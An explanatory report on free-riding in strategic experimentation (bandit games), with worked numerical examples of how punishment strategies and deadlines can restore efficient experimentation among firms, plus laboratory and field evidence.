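# Remedies for free-riding on other people's experiments

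## The free-riding problem and what an efficient solution would look like

Economists use the term strategic experimentation for situations in which several people or firms face the same untested option and can see one another's results. Whoever tries the option bears the burden of trying it, while the result is useful to all of them. Each therefore has a reason to let somebody else go first, and when they all act on it, the group learns less than it should, and learns it later. Economists have worked on the problem since about 1990 and have proposed many remedies, including subsidies, prizes and rules about publishing data. How much a remedy is worth depends on how much the group loses without it.

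*Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) gives the choice between a familiar restaurant and a new one as an everyday example. Suppose some colleagues have lunch every day at a place they know to be decent, and a new one opens across the street. Anyone who tries it may waste a lunch, but if it turns out to be better, she will tell the others and all of them will eat better for years. The benefit to those who did not risk their own lunch is an informational externality. Free-riding means running fewer trials of one's own and relying on other people's results instead. Each colleague considers only her own present and future lunches and does better by waiting, so free-riding doesn't require laziness or dishonesty.

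### Five firms and one untested option

Suppose five identical firms each decide at every moment how to divide their capacity between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option pays 1 a year. The risky option is either good for all five firms or bad for all five. If it is good, a firm that puts its whole capacity into it receives lump sums of 10 at random times, at an average rate of 0.2 a year (one every five years), for an average income of 2 a year. If it is bad, it pays nothing. The firms discount the future at 0.1 a year, so an income of 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. Every firm sees the others' choices and results.

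Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) devised this set-up in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (a "bandit" is a slot machine whose odds the player doesn't know). They had in mind health authorities deciding how many patients should get a new drug, and oil companies deciding how much to drill at an undrilled site. The set-up is convenient because a bad option never produces a success, so a single success proves that the risky option is good. Economists call such news conclusive. After a success, all five firms switch to the risky option permanently and have nothing left to learn from each other. A trial here therefore means using the risky option before any firm has had a success, and a firm-year is one firm running trials at full capacity for one year.

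What the firms know at any moment comes down to one number, the belief *p*, which is the probability they currently give to the risky option being good. Let it start at 1/2. Failed trials push it down gradually. Over *x* firm-years of trials, a bad option is certain to produce no success, and a good one produces none with probability $e^{-0.2x}$. By Bayes' rule the odds of good against bad shrink by exactly that factor:

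$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, e^{-0.2x}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting belief. From even odds, one firm-year without a success brings the belief to 0.45, and five bring it to 0.27. One firm failing for five years and five firms failing for one year have the same effect on the belief.

### Where one firm stops and where five should

A firm that spends a year on the risky option gives up the safe payoff of 1 for an expected payoff of 2*p*, an expected loss of 1 − 2*p*. This loss is zero at the starting belief of *p* = 1/2 and becomes positive only as failures lower *p*.

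Against this stands the chance of a success, which arrives at a rate of 0.2*p* a year. A success raises a firm's income from 1 to 2 a year for ever, a gain worth 10 today. A firm-year of trials is therefore worth 0.2*p* × 10 = 2*p* to each firm, including the four that did not run it. (Strictly, this is the value at the point where the firms would otherwise give up and go back to the safe option. At higher beliefs they already expect to find out before long, and one more trial adds less. For finding the stopping point, 2*p* is exactly right.)

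A firm on its own keeps running trials as long as its own benefit covers the cost, so it stops where 2*p* = 1 − 2*p*, at *p* = 1/4. A planner who chooses all five firms' trials to maximize their average payoff counts the benefit five times and the cost once, and so stops where 10*p* = 1 − 2*p*, at *p* = 1/12.

The formula for the odds converts these two stopping beliefs into quantities of trials. For a lone firm's belief to fall from 1/2 to 1/4, the odds must fall to 1 to 3, which takes ln 3 / 0.2, or about 5.5 firm-years without a success. For the planner's belief to fall to 1/12, the odds must fall to 1 to 11, which takes about 12 firm-years. If the option is good, 5.5 firm-years of trials will reveal it with probability 67%, and 12 will do so with probability 91%. The planner accepts the remaining 9% chance of abandoning a good option because, past 1/12, further search costs the five firms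 together more than it is worth to them. If the option is bad, the planner gives up 12 firm-years of safe income, compared with 5.5 for a lone firm. The planner's number of trials balances the risk of abandoning a good option against the income lost on a bad one.

For other numbers the same comparison gives a general formula. Write *s* for the safe payoff, *g* for the average payoff of a good risky option, λ for the rate of successes, *r* for the discount rate and *N* for the number of firms. The planner stops where *N*λ*p*(*g* − *s*)/*r* = *s* − *gp*, and solving for *p* gives

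$$p^*_N = \frac{rs}{rg + N\lambda (g-s)}$$

which is 1/(2*N* + 2) for the five firms' numbers. The efficient stopping belief falls as the group grows, as its members become more patient, and as the safe option gets worse.

### Why firms left to themselves stop early and slow down

Markov perfect equilibrium is the benchmark in most of the literature. In this equilibrium, each of the five firms decides by looking only at the current belief, ignoring who did what before, and each firm's plan is its best reply to the plans of the other four.

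The firms run no trials at any belief below 1/4. At *p* = 0.2, for example, a firm-year of trials would cost the firm that ran it 0.6 and bring it only 0.4, so no firm runs one, even though it would bring the five together 2.0. The firm also can't hope to benefit by getting the others to start again. Another failure would make them more pessimistic, and after a success the firm would already know all it needs to know, so their further trials would be of no use to it.

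Above 1/4, firms can still run fewer trials than the planner would want. Take *p* = 0.40, where a year of trials costs 0.20. A lone firm gains 0.28 from its trials, so it continues. If it has four neighbours running trials at full capacity, as the planner would want, they will probably find out soon whether the option is good even without its help. Its gain from its own trials then falls to 0.09, so it pauses, although the five firms together would still gain 0.45 from those trials. The other firms face the same choice, but they cannot all pause, because then each would want to start again. They settle on a level of effort low enough that each firm is indifferent between doing a little more and a little less.

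Under the formula that Keller and colleagues derive for the equilibrium in which all firms behave alike, the firms run trials at full capacity only while the belief is above 0.476. At 0.40 each uses about 12% of its capacity, so five firms together do a little over half of what one firm would do alone. At 0.30 each uses less than 1%. A lone firm takes 4.2 years to bring the belief down to 0.30. Five firms would take about ten months at full capacity, but in equilibrium they take about 19 years. The belief never quite reaches 1/4, because effort falls towards zero as the belief approaches it. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) point out in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* that the total number of trials over all time is the same as if there were only one firm.

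Free-riding harms both the amount and the speed of experimentation. The amount is the number of firm-years of trials before everyone gives up, which is 5.5 when it should be 12. The speed is the number of firms running trials at a given moment. Either can change without the other, and we can value the loss from each separately. For each way of running the trials, the table gives the constant yearly income that would be worth as much to a firm, on average, when judged from the start.

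| How the firms run their trials | Firm-years before giving up | Equivalent yearly income per firm |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 | 1.00 |
| One firm with no neighbours | 5.5 | 1.19 |
| Five firms in the symmetric Markov equilibrium | approaches 5.5, never gets there | 1.22 |
| Five firms taking equal turns, one at a time, down to 1/12 | 12 | 1.29 |
| Five firms at full speed, down to 1/4 | 5.5 | 1.30 |
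| Five firms at full speed, down to 1/12 (efficient) | 12 | 1.36 |

In equilibrium, a firm gains only 0.03 a year from having four neighbours who share every result, when it could have gained 0.17. Correcting only the speed of experimentation, or only the amount, recovers roughly half of the value lost to free-riding. The two corrections have nearly equal effects only because of the numbers used here. If firms were more impatient, delay would matter more.

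The result that five firms stop at the same belief as a single firm depends on good news being conclusive. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999), the article that founded this literature, studied options whose payoffs fluctuate constantly, so that beliefs drift up as well as down. This gives a firm another reason to run trials, because an encouraging result makes the others more hopeful, they start experimenting again, and the firm learns from them. Bolton and Harris call this the encouragement effect. In a five-player example from *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021), an efficient group stops at a belief of 0.27, a lone player at 0.45 and the players in equilibrium at 0.40, so the effect closes less than a third of the gap between the lone player and the efficient group. The slowdown in experimentation also remains.

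Firms can also do better than the symmetric equilibrium by taking turns, with some running trials while others wait. Keller and colleagues show that this speeds up experimentation, and that the gain is larger when the firms share the burden more evenly. It does not increase the total amount of experimentation if the firms swap roles a finite number of times. The firm that runs the last trial knows that nobody will follow, so it faces a lone firm's choice and stops at 1/4. With infinitely many ever-shorter turns there is no last trial, and the amount can come arbitrarily close to the efficient one, though still too slowly. Actual firms seem unlikely to do this. Hörner and colleagues treat it as a quirk of modelling time as continuous, with no counterpart when firms can change course only at intervals, and instead get better outcomes by letting firms react to one another's past behaviour.

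### Do people really behave this way?

The evidence broadly supports the prediction that people free-ride, but it is weaker on the exact form this takes. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had subjects play a game of this kind and found behaviour consistent with strategic free-riding. Subjects switched back and forth often instead of following simple stopping rules, and at times one "lonely pioneer" ran trials while the others watched. This looks more like the turn-taking equilibria than the symmetric one.

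The best measurement outside the laboratory comes from the North Sea. An exploration well is almost a pure experiment, since it is expensive and its result tells neighbouring firms something about their own blocks. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) estimated a model of drilling decisions on British data from 1964 to 1990, then simulated firms that had no reason to wait because they expected to learn nothing from other firms' future wells. Exploration happened about a year and a half earlier, the number of exploration wells drilled by 1990 rose by 7.7%, and the industry's total surplus rose by 52%. Most of the loss from free-riding seems to have come from delay, though the split between delayed and lost wells depends partly on where the data end, since a well postponed past 1990 counts as never drilled. The 52% is also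 a rough upper limit, because the simulated firms are wrong about their rivals, who do keep drilling, and no policy could reproduce that exactly.

In Kenya, according to *The complexity of multidimensional learning in agriculture* (2024), researchers invited randomly chosen farmers to take part in trials comparing combinations of inputs over three seasons. The farmers took up more of the new inputs even though the trials at first lowered their profits. Rachid Laajaj and Karen Macours, who ran the study, explain in the podcast *Why farmers struggle to adopt new agricultural technology* that the most skilled farmers went first and lost the most from their mistakes, while their neighbours watched and then adopted at a fraction of the cost. This shows the externality, but not that anyone held back because of it. *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique* (2002) offers suggestive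 evidence of holding back. Farmers who knew a few sunflower adopters were more likely to plant sunflower than farmers who knew none, but beyond some point knowing more adopters made them less likely to. Farmers waiting for others to do the learning would produce this inverse U. Survey data like these can't rule out every other explanation, but it is hard to think of one that explains both the rise and the fall as naturally.

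### What to ask of a remedy

A remedy may repair only one of the two losses. A scheme that gets all five firms running trials at full capacity but lets them quit at 1/4 restores only the speed of experimentation, while one that keeps a single firm going down to 1/12 restores only the amount. A remedy can also go too far by funding trials below 1/12, which are not worth running even for the five firms together.

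The harder question is what someone must be able to observe for the remedy to work. In the example everything is public, but real firms rarely see everything. A rival may know that a trial is under way but not its result, or know the result but not how much effort went into it. Paying for trials requires someone to check that they took place, which paying only for successes does not. More visibility does not always help, however. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a team working on a joint project in which members see any breakthrough at once but cannot see each other's effort. The members work harder than they would if effort were visible. When colleagues can see someone slacking, they take the lack of success as weaker evidence against the project, so they stay more optimistic and work more, which rewards the slacker. The effect reverses if the team learns through accidents instead of successes,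 because visible slacking then leaves the others more pessimistic and they cut back too, which hurts the slacker.

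## Punishing firms that stop experimenting

Under the Markov benchmark, a firm that pauses at a belief of 0.40 loses only the results it would have produced itself, because the other four base their choices only on the belief. With history-dependent strategies, firms can also respond to who did what before, so each can keep experimenting only as long as the others do. This remedy only requires firms to watch one another and react, without public money or an authority to run it.

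Hörner and colleagues worked out the most that any such arrangement can achieve, which depends almost entirely on how news about the risky option arrives. For some kinds of news, punishment eliminates free-riding, but for the conclusive news in the running example, it corrects only the speed of experimentation.

### A normal state and a punishment state

Hörner and colleagues let firms change course only at fixed dates, for example once a week, while income and information keep arriving in between. In fully continuous time, "react as soon as somebody stops" is hard to define, because there is no next moment at which to react. After solving the game, they let the gap between dates shrink towards zero and examine which payoffs remain possible in the limit.

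The firms follow a plan with two states. In the normal state, they all run trials at full capacity when the belief is above a low threshold and use the safe option below it. If a single firm deviates, all of them switch to the punishment state at the next date. The threshold there is close to 1, so in practice every firm uses the safe option, even at beliefs where the risky option would pay more right now. If one firm deviates during the punishment, it continues. Otherwise, a public lottery decides whether the group returns to the normal state.

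The plan uses a lottery to make firms willing to sit out. At optimistic beliefs, each firm would rather run trials on its own than wait, so the lottery compensates it with a chance of returning to full group effort. At beliefs where a firm would stop anyway, the plan can set that chance to zero.

All the firms, including the one that deviated, act alike in both states, so this is a strongly symmetric equilibrium. Singling out the deviator would not help the group in the limit, because Hörner and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of any kind then gives the firms a higher average payoff than the best strongly symmetric one, or a lower average than the worst. The worst one, which is the harshest possible threat, gives each firm what it would earn with no neighbours, since any firm can ignore the others and experiment alone.

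### How the threat can make a firm choose as the planner would

At a belief of 0.2 in the running example, no firm runs trials, because a firm-year costs it 0.6 and brings it only 0.4. Now suppose that if any firm pauses, the other four stop for good. The firm that paused would stop too, because a lone firm stops at a belief of 1/4. Each firm would therefore choose between trials by all five firms, worth 2.0 to it, and no trials at all. It would compare 2.0 with 0.6, as the planner does, and by the same reasoning the firms would keep running trials until the belief fell to 1/12.

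The threat is weakened because the others react only at the next date. While one firm pauses, the other four are still running trials, and one of them may succeed. If that success makes everyone so optimistic that the firm that paused would be willing to experiment alone, the threat becomes much less of a deterrent.

This matters most just above the stopping belief. Without a success, the belief is about to fall below the threshold and everybody will stop anyway, whether or not somebody paused. The punishment can only hurt in the event of a success. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2015), in *Strongly Symmetric Equilibria in Bandit Games*, put the two sides of the decision next to each other for news that comes as separate successes. Write λ(*p*) for the expected rate of successes per firm at belief *p*, *m*(*p*) for the risky option's expected income and *j*(*p*) for the belief just after one success.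 Let *W* be a firm's value, as a yearly income, when the group carries on at full effort, and *L* the value to a lone firm. The lowest stopping belief that punishment can sustain is the *p* at which

$$N\lambda(p)\,[W(j(p)) - s] \;-\; (N-1)\lambda(p)\,[L(j(p)) - s] \;=\; r\,[s - m(p)]$$

The right-hand side is what a firm saves by pausing, and the left-hand side is what it loses. A firm that pauses has a chance of success from only the other *N* − 1 firms and is then on its own, instead of having a chance of success from all *N* firms followed by full cooperation.

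### Conclusive successes: speed without amount

In the running example, every firm earns 2 a year after a success, whether or not the others cooperate, so *W* and *L* both equal 2. Most of the left-hand side then cancels, leaving the same condition a lone firm would use, which is to stop at 1/4.

Suppose the five firms agree to continue experimenting down to 1/12. In the last week before that point, a firm that pauses can't lose any future trials, because none are planned, so it pauses. The week before then becomes the last one, and firms pause then too. The agreement unravels back to 1/4, where a firm's own chance of success is enough to keep it experimenting.

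Above 1/4, the other firms do have something to take away from a firm that stops. At 0.40, a firm can expect the equivalent of 1.17 a year in a group that works at full speed down to 1/4, and 1.08 on its own. That difference is worth 0.90 today, while pausing for a month saves less than 0.02, so full effort is easy to sustain there. If nothing succeeds, the five firms reach 1/4 in about thirteen months. In the same yearly terms as before, punishment raises each firm's income from 1.22 to 1.30, compared with an efficient level of 1.36.

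The simple two-state plan fails close to 1/4, where belonging to the group is worth hardly more than being alone. In that range, the proof by Hörner and colleagues instead has the firms randomize, and it uses the several equilibria of this kind to reward or punish earlier behavior. The range shrinks to nothing as the firms react faster.

### Successes that prove less

Punishment works better when a bad option also succeeds occasionally. Suppose that in the running example a bad option pays the same lump sums of 10, but a quarter as often as a good one. A success then multiplies the odds that the option is good by four, but doesn't prove it. By the article's formulas, an efficient group of five stops at a belief of about 0.083, much as before, and a lone firm stops at 0.19. The best punishment plan keeps all five firms experimenting until the belief falls to 0.10, which closes most of the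 gap between the lone firm's stopping point and the efficient one.

It falls short of full efficiency because one success at 0.083 lifts the belief to 0.27, where even a lone firm would continue. Full efficiency is possible exactly when a success at the efficient stopping belief leaves the belief no higher than the one at which a lone firm stops. *L* then equals the safe income, the second term in the equation disappears, and the planner's condition remains. This would happen if the same average incomes came in payments of 1 that arrived ten times as often. Information would arrive so much faster that the efficient group would continue until the belief fell to 0.012, and a lone firm until it fell to 0.050. A success at 0.012 would raise the belief only to 0.046, so everyone would still stop if somebody had paused.

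Having more firms helps, contrary to what one would expect of a free-riding problem. The efficient outcome is out of reach whenever a bad option succeeds at 1/*N* of the good one's rate or less, so in a larger group successes can be more informative before they rule out efficiency. The best sustainable stopping belief also falls as the group grows, except with conclusive news, when group size has no effect on it. Patience helps too, because impatient firms give little weight to future punishment.

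Hörner and colleagues give a five-player example in which a success multiplies the odds by five, with these stopping beliefs:

| Who decides | Stopping belief |
|---|---|
| Efficient group | 0.270 |
| Best equilibrium with punishment | 0.399 |
| Symmetric Markov equilibrium | 0.450 |
| Lone player | 0.455 |

Punishment closes about 30% of the gap between the belief at which a lone player stops experimenting and the belief at which an efficient group would stop, compared with about 3% for the Markov equilibrium. The improvement is larger when measured in payoffs. At a belief of 0.450, where the Markov players stop experimenting, the best equilibrium with punishment captures 52.5% of the gain that full cooperation would bring over playing alone.

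### Continuous noisy results: full efficiency

If income from the risky option fluctuates constantly, as in Bolton and Harris's model, and the fluctuations carry information, punishment can bring the group arbitrarily close to the efficient outcome. This part of the theorem follows from comparing how fast two small quantities shrink.

A firm just above the stopping belief may consider pausing until the next date. The saving is proportional to the length of the pause, so a pause a hundred times shorter saves a hundredth as much. But by pausing, the firm gives up the chance that the belief rises in that time to where the group's continued trials are valuable. A belief driven by continuous noise moves like a random walk, whose typical distance grows with the square root of time, so in a hundredth of the time it still covers a tenth of the distance. Downward moves don't cancel the upward ones,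 because below the threshold the firm collects the safe income whatever happens. The proof uses a more cautious bound, which shrinks to about a thirtieth instead of a tenth, but the loss still outweighs the saving when the dates are close together.

The threat is also credible. After such a short time the belief has almost certainly moved only a little and is still in the range where a lone firm would stop. Everyone stops, including the firm that paused, and the planner's comparison applies. The argument fails with separate successes, because the chance of a success within a short period is proportional to the period's length. The loss and the saving then shrink at the same rate, so the result depends on their actual sizes, which is why the equation above is needed.

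The article's other five-player example, used earlier to illustrate the encouragement effect, adds a weak continuous signal to the lump sums. Here punishment keeps the group experimenting until its belief falls to the efficient stopping point. Two of the printed stopping beliefs seem to be slips. The article's own formulas give about 0.23 instead of 0.27 for the efficient group, and 0.41 instead of 0.45 for the lone player. The corrected lone-player value is barely above the Markov players' 0.40, so the encouragement effect closes much less of the gap between the lone player and the efficient group, and punishment closes more.

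Hörner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that punishment would also work fully when firms learn from breakdowns instead of successes. Near the efficient stopping point, a breakdown makes everyone more pessimistic, and the absence of one makes them only slightly more hopeful. Either way, a lone firm would still want to stop, so the others can carry out the threat.

### Turn-taking, where the belief does the punishing

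Keller and colleagues describe firms taking turns to experiment, with infinitely many turns that get ever shorter. In the running example, this keeps firms experimenting at beliefs below 1/4, and no one has to remember who did what. Each firm starts its turn only when the belief has fallen to an agreed level. If a firm skips its turn, the belief stays where it is, so the next firm never starts and experimentation ends.

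At a belief of 0.09, for example, a firm-year of trials costs the firm running it 0.82 and is worth 0.18 to every firm. A full round of five equal turns is worth 0.90 to each firm, so a firm gains by taking its turn if the other four turns depend on it.

With fixed dates, some firm has to take the last turn, so the backward reasoning applies again. Hörner and colleagues show that when news is conclusive, no firm in any equilibrium of their game runs trials once belief falls below the level at which a lone firm would stop.

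### What real firms would need

Punishment works only if firms can see one another's trials. A rig on a neighbouring block is hard to hide, but a drug company can presumably slow trial recruitment for months before outsiders notice. If firms observe effort with error, the group will sometimes punish a firm that did nothing wrong, and Hörner and colleagues note that strongly symmetric equilibria can then be inferior to others. Results may be hidden too, and Renault, Solan and Vieille find that firms may even run too many trials when payoffs are private.

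Firms must also react quickly relative to the length of the trials. Five firms experimenting at full speed bring the belief from 0.40 down to 1/4 in about eight months. If the others take a year to discover that one firm has stopped, they have no experiments left to withhold as punishment. The efficiency result for continuous news is equally fragile when reactions are slow, because it requires the belief to barely move between dates. With long gaps the belief can move a long way, and noisy income is then no better than separate successes. Hörner and colleagues note that their way of dividing time into periods is only one of several, and that others might give different answers.

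The firms may also differ. Suppose one of the five earns 1.3 from the safe option instead of 1. At a belief of 0.40, its trials cost 0.5 a year instead of 0.2, and a success is worth 7 to it instead of 10. It has more to gain from pausing and less to lose from being left alone, so a common threshold will suit either this firm or the other four, but not both. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) study two players who differ in this way, looking only at Markov equilibria. When the difference is large enough for each player to follow a simple stopping rule, the one with the better safe option experiments less, which they offer as a reason why so many innovations come from startups. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) let the two players differ in how good they are at exploring, and find that all Markov equilibria lead to the same amount of experimentation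 but not the same speed. It is unknown how much punishment could add among unequal firms, but Hörner and colleagues identify the worst punishment a group can impose on one of its members, which any plan to punish unequal firms would use.

The threat is credible in the usual sense, because at every point each firm does best by following the plan if it expects the others to. That definition ignores that the firms might talk to each other, which worries me less than it should worry most theorists.

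The definition leaves out renegotiation. Once a punishment has started at 0.40, all five firms expect about 1.08 a year instead of the 1.17 they could have, and the four that did nothing wrong suffer as much as the one that paused. All five would gain by ending the punishment and resuming experiments. If each firm expects this in advance, the threat deters nobody. Hörner and colleagues do not analyse the problem. A punishment that made the guilty firm run trials alone while the others watched would be easier to keep up, since the others would have no reason to call it off, but whether firms could sustain it is an open question.

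### A laboratory test

The same game usually has many equilibria, including the Markov ones in which nobody punishes anybody, so which one people play is an empirical question. To find out, Hoelzemann and Klein recruited 100 students in Sydney in 2017 and put them in groups of two or three. Each group played six games on computers that updated every second and showed everyone's choices and payoffs. The safe option paid 10 a second. The risky option had an even chance of being good, in which case it paid 2,500 about once every 100 seconds, and otherwise it paid nothing. A game could end at any moment, which stood in for discounting, and lasted two minutes on average.

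In half of the groups, the risky option had the same quality for all members, so they could learn from each other. In the control groups, each member's option was good or bad independently of the others', so members had nothing to learn from each other. Because news was conclusive, in the best equilibrium everyone uses the risky option until the belief reaches 0.233, the point where a lone player would stop. Players in the control groups should do the same. If people played the best equilibrium, the two kinds of group would differ only in how fast they learned.

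| | Pairs, shared quality | Pairs, control | Trios, shared quality | Trios, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the risky option at beliefs where Markov players free-ride | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Players who followed a single stopping rule | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one player on the risky option | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches per player per game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
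| Average payoff | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

The differences in behaviour are large, and Hoelzemann and Klein reject the best equilibrium as a description of how the subjects played. The subjects could follow a simple stopping rule, since most people in the control groups did. They also understood that the others' results were useful. When the quality was shared, eye-tracking showed that they looked at their partners' payoffs much more, and they earned more. They seem to have preferred taking turns, and Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that people may simply find the idea attractive.

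The evidence for the Markov equilibria is weaker than the evidence against the best equilibrium. Pairs spent 59% of their total time on the risky option, which is almost equally close to both predictions, so the rejection of the best equilibrium rests on the pattern of play. Subjects with shared quality also held back when their beliefs were optimistic, which no equilibrium predicts. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that these subjects tried to free-ride and misjudged when to begin, and the data support this for pairs but not for trios.

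The stakes were also small. Moving from a Markov equilibrium to the best equilibrium would have raised a player's expected payoff by 10 to 15 points out of about 1,700, a gain worth 10 to 15 Australian cents. Subjects passed up this gain, which would have required them to coordinate on a threat without being able to discuss it. Firms in the running example would gain about 7% of their income, and they can talk to each other, which makes it easier to agree on a punishment but also easier to call it off.

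## Deadlines

Punishment only works if firms watch one another and react quickly. A deadline, meaning a commitment to end all trials at a fixed date whatever the firms believe by then, requires neither. Five firms with a one-year deadline stop after a year even if they are still hopeful, while five firms that stop at a belief of 1/4 continue for as long as it takes to get there. Ending trials early helps, even though the problem is too few trials, because it leaves each firm less time to rely on the others' trials.

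### Thirteen months for the five firms

If the five firms in the running example experiment at full speed without a success, their belief that the option is good falls to 1/4 in about thirteen months. Suppose they commit to running no trials after that date. When the belief is 0.40, about eight months remain. If the option is good, the other four firms have only a 43% chance of discovering it in that time, and since they are already at full capacity, they can't make up for a firm that pauses. A firm's own trials therefore bring it 0.37 a year and cost it 0.20, so it keeps going. Without the deadline, and with the others continuing until the belief falls to 1/12, its trials would bring it only 0.09 a year.

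All five firms run trials at full capacity until the end, and each earns the equivalent of 1.30 a year, the same as under punishment. No deadline can do better, because on the last day a firm weighs only its own gain against its own cost, and below 1/4 the cost is larger.

A deadline must be neither too short nor too long. Each firm earns 1.19 under a six-month deadline, no more than it would earn with no neighbours, and any deadline shorter than about eight months is worse than no deadline. Under a two-year deadline, if one firm paused, the others would have time to make up for it, so free-riding would return.

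Hörner and Skrzypacz point to a harsher rule, under which a firm that goes back to the safe option can never leave it again. No firm can then stop experimenting and still benefit from the others' results, so the efficient outcome becomes an equilibrium, with all five firms continuing to 1/12. But somebody must stop a firm that quit from using what the others later discover, which seems both hard to enforce and wasteful for a drug or a farming method.

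### A shared project with hidden effort

The best-known argument for deadlines comes from *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011), which studies a team working on a project that may be impossible. The members see a success at once and benefit from it equally, but they can't see how hard the others work. Effort costs the same whether the project is good or bad, whereas in the running example a trial of a good option covers its own cost.

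The running example needs a small change here. Suppose full-time work on the project costs a firm 0.5 a year, and the project pays nothing until the first success, which ends it and is worth 10 to each of the five firms. A good project still succeeds at a rate of 0.2 per firm-year. A lone firm gives up when its belief *p* that the project is good falls to 1/4, as before, because its expected gain from work, 2*p* a year, then equals the cost of 0.5. An efficient group of five gives up at 1/20, because each firm's work is worth 10*p* a year to the group.

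Each firm is tempted to postpone its work a little. If another firm succeeds in the meantime, the work becomes unnecessary and the firm saves its cost. If nobody does, the firm has merely delayed whatever it stood to gain. Write *u* for each firm's effort as a share of its capacity, *c* for the cost of effort and *v* for the value of a success to each firm. Firms are willing to work at an intermediate pace when the two sides balance:

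$$(N-1)\,u\,\lambda p\,c \;=\; r\,(\lambda p v - c)$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the others succeed, multiplied by the cost saved. The right-hand side is the interest lost by delaying the net gain. At a belief of 1/2, each of the five firms works at 25% of its capacity. As failures lower the belief, the net gain and the effort shrink. Both would reach zero at a belief of 1/4, but the belief only approaches that level, so the collaboration dwindles without ending.

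Larger teams are slower. In the equation, the total work a firm's partners must do to keep it indifferent is the same for any team size. The firm's own share shrinks as the team grows, so the team as a whole does less work. Two firms need 3.2 years to bring the belief down to 0.30, five need 5.2 and ten need 5.8. A single firm, which has no partners to free-ride on, needs 4.2.

On the last day before a deadline, firms can no longer postpone work, so they all work at full capacity if the belief is still above 1/4. Shortly before that, a firm that postpones risks reaching the deadline with nothing, since its partners are already working as hard as they can. Earlier, the partners have enough time to succeed without it, so postponing is worthwhile again. In the example, the best deadline is about nine and a half months, the longest that keeps all five firms at full capacity from the start.

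At the deadline, the firms believe there is a 31% chance that the project is good. Another firm-year of work would cost 0.5 and bring the group 3.1, but the firms have promised to stop. If the project is good, they have a 54% chance of finding out by the deadline, compared with a 67% chance of eventually finding out if they had continued slowly without one. The table gives the project's present value to each firm at the start.

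| Effort | Deadline | Value per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the others | None | 1.13 |
| Hidden | None | 2.30 |
| Visible or hidden | Nine and a half months | 2.31 |
| Efficient | None needed | 3.51 |

A deadline doubles the value of the project when effort is visible but adds almost nothing when effort is hidden, because the gain in speed and the loss in total work then nearly cancel out. Without a deadline, a firm benefits from being seen to slack because this keeps the others optimistic, as in the joint project that Hörner and Skrzypacz describe. At a belief of 1/2, each firm works at only 6% of capacity. Better monitoring therefore makes this team worse off, though it helps a team that learns from breakdowns, as Bonatti and Hörner show in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*. Under the deadline, every firm already works at full capacity, so more optimism can't produce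 more work and visibility no longer matters.

Georgiadis (2017) writes in *Deadlines and infrequent monitoring in the dynamic provision of public goods* that the right deadline makes the outcome of *Collaborating* fully efficient. No deadline can do that in this example, because no firm works at a belief below 1/4, even on the last day, while an efficient group would keep working until the belief falls to 1/20.

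Unequal pay might make the deadline unnecessary. Weinschenk (2011), in *Procrastination in Teams, Contract Design and Discrimination*, finds that a team that shares the reward equally starts working only shortly before the time limit, and that its best contract rewards members differently. Weinschenk (2016), in *Procrastination in teams and contract design*, concludes that deadlines do not benefit a team that can write optimal contracts and adjust its efforts frequently. This assumes a reward that the team can divide. Competing firms that only learn from each other's trials would first have to agree to pay each other, and if they could do that, they would have less need of a remedy.

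### Partners who hide their successes

In the models so far, everyone sees a success immediately. In *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn 2014), two partners can hide their successes from each other. For example, the partners could be two entrepreneurs trying to raise money for a venture, where neither knows how much the other has raised until the other tells her. The venture is known to be feasible. The first success adds more to its value than the second, waiting costs both partners money, and either can launch at any time.

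A partner who has succeeded has a reason to keep quiet. If she reveals her success, the other partner stops working, because a second success isn't worth the effort to him. If she hides it, he may succeed too, which benefits her. Whether she gains by hiding it depends on how hard he is working, and that depends on how close the deadline is. When the deadline is far off, both work slowly, and a partner who succeeds launches immediately. When it is near, both work hard until they succeed and then hide their success, so nothing launches before the deadline.

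Suppose a first success is worth 10 to each partner and a second is worth 5. Full-time work costs 6 a year and produces one success a year on average, and waiting costs each partner 0.9 a year. By the article's formulas, partners without a deadline work at 15% of capacity and launch after 3.3 years on average. With a deadline of 4.4 years, both partners hide any success until the deadline, so they always launch after 4.4 years. The deadline lengthens the average delay and leaves the partners no better off.

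The best deadline is 1.6 years. Each partner works at full capacity until she succeeds, and the project is worth 6.6 to each of them instead of 4.0. A longer deadline, up to 4.4 years, produces the same total effort and only adds waiting. With more partners, a deadline can keep everyone working at full capacity for less time, because each partner thinks it more likely that someone else has already succeeded.

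The deadline helps here only because partners can hide their successes. If they had to reveal successes at once, any deadline would lower their welfare, because the project is known to be feasible and slow work delays only the launch. In *Collaborating*, slow work also delays finding out whether the project is possible. Campbell and colleagues also prove that, under the best deadline, partners do better when they can hide successes. This result counts against combining deadlines with disclosure rules, though it applies to partners who share one payoff, not to rivals who could each use the hidden discovery.

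### Projects that need an unknown amount of work

A rush before the deadline is weak evidence that people were slacking earlier. Among 2,011 student teams in *iGEM* (2023), work on each team's project website piled up as the deadline approached. *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann, 2025) models a team that doesn't know how much total effort its project requires. Members can't see each other's effort, and doubling effort makes it four times as burdensome. In this model, effort rises just before the deadline both in equilibrium and in the plan that maximizes the team's welfare, because the team must fit the work it still wants to do into less time.

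Past effort can encourage or discourage a team, depending on the kind of project. If each hour of work brings completion closer, as when a team works through a finite list of possibilities, members work early because it makes everyone's later effort more productive. If failure so far suggests that the project is impossible, early work discourages the others, and free-riding gets worse. The untested options in this report are of the second kind, and Külpmann recommends smaller teams for them.

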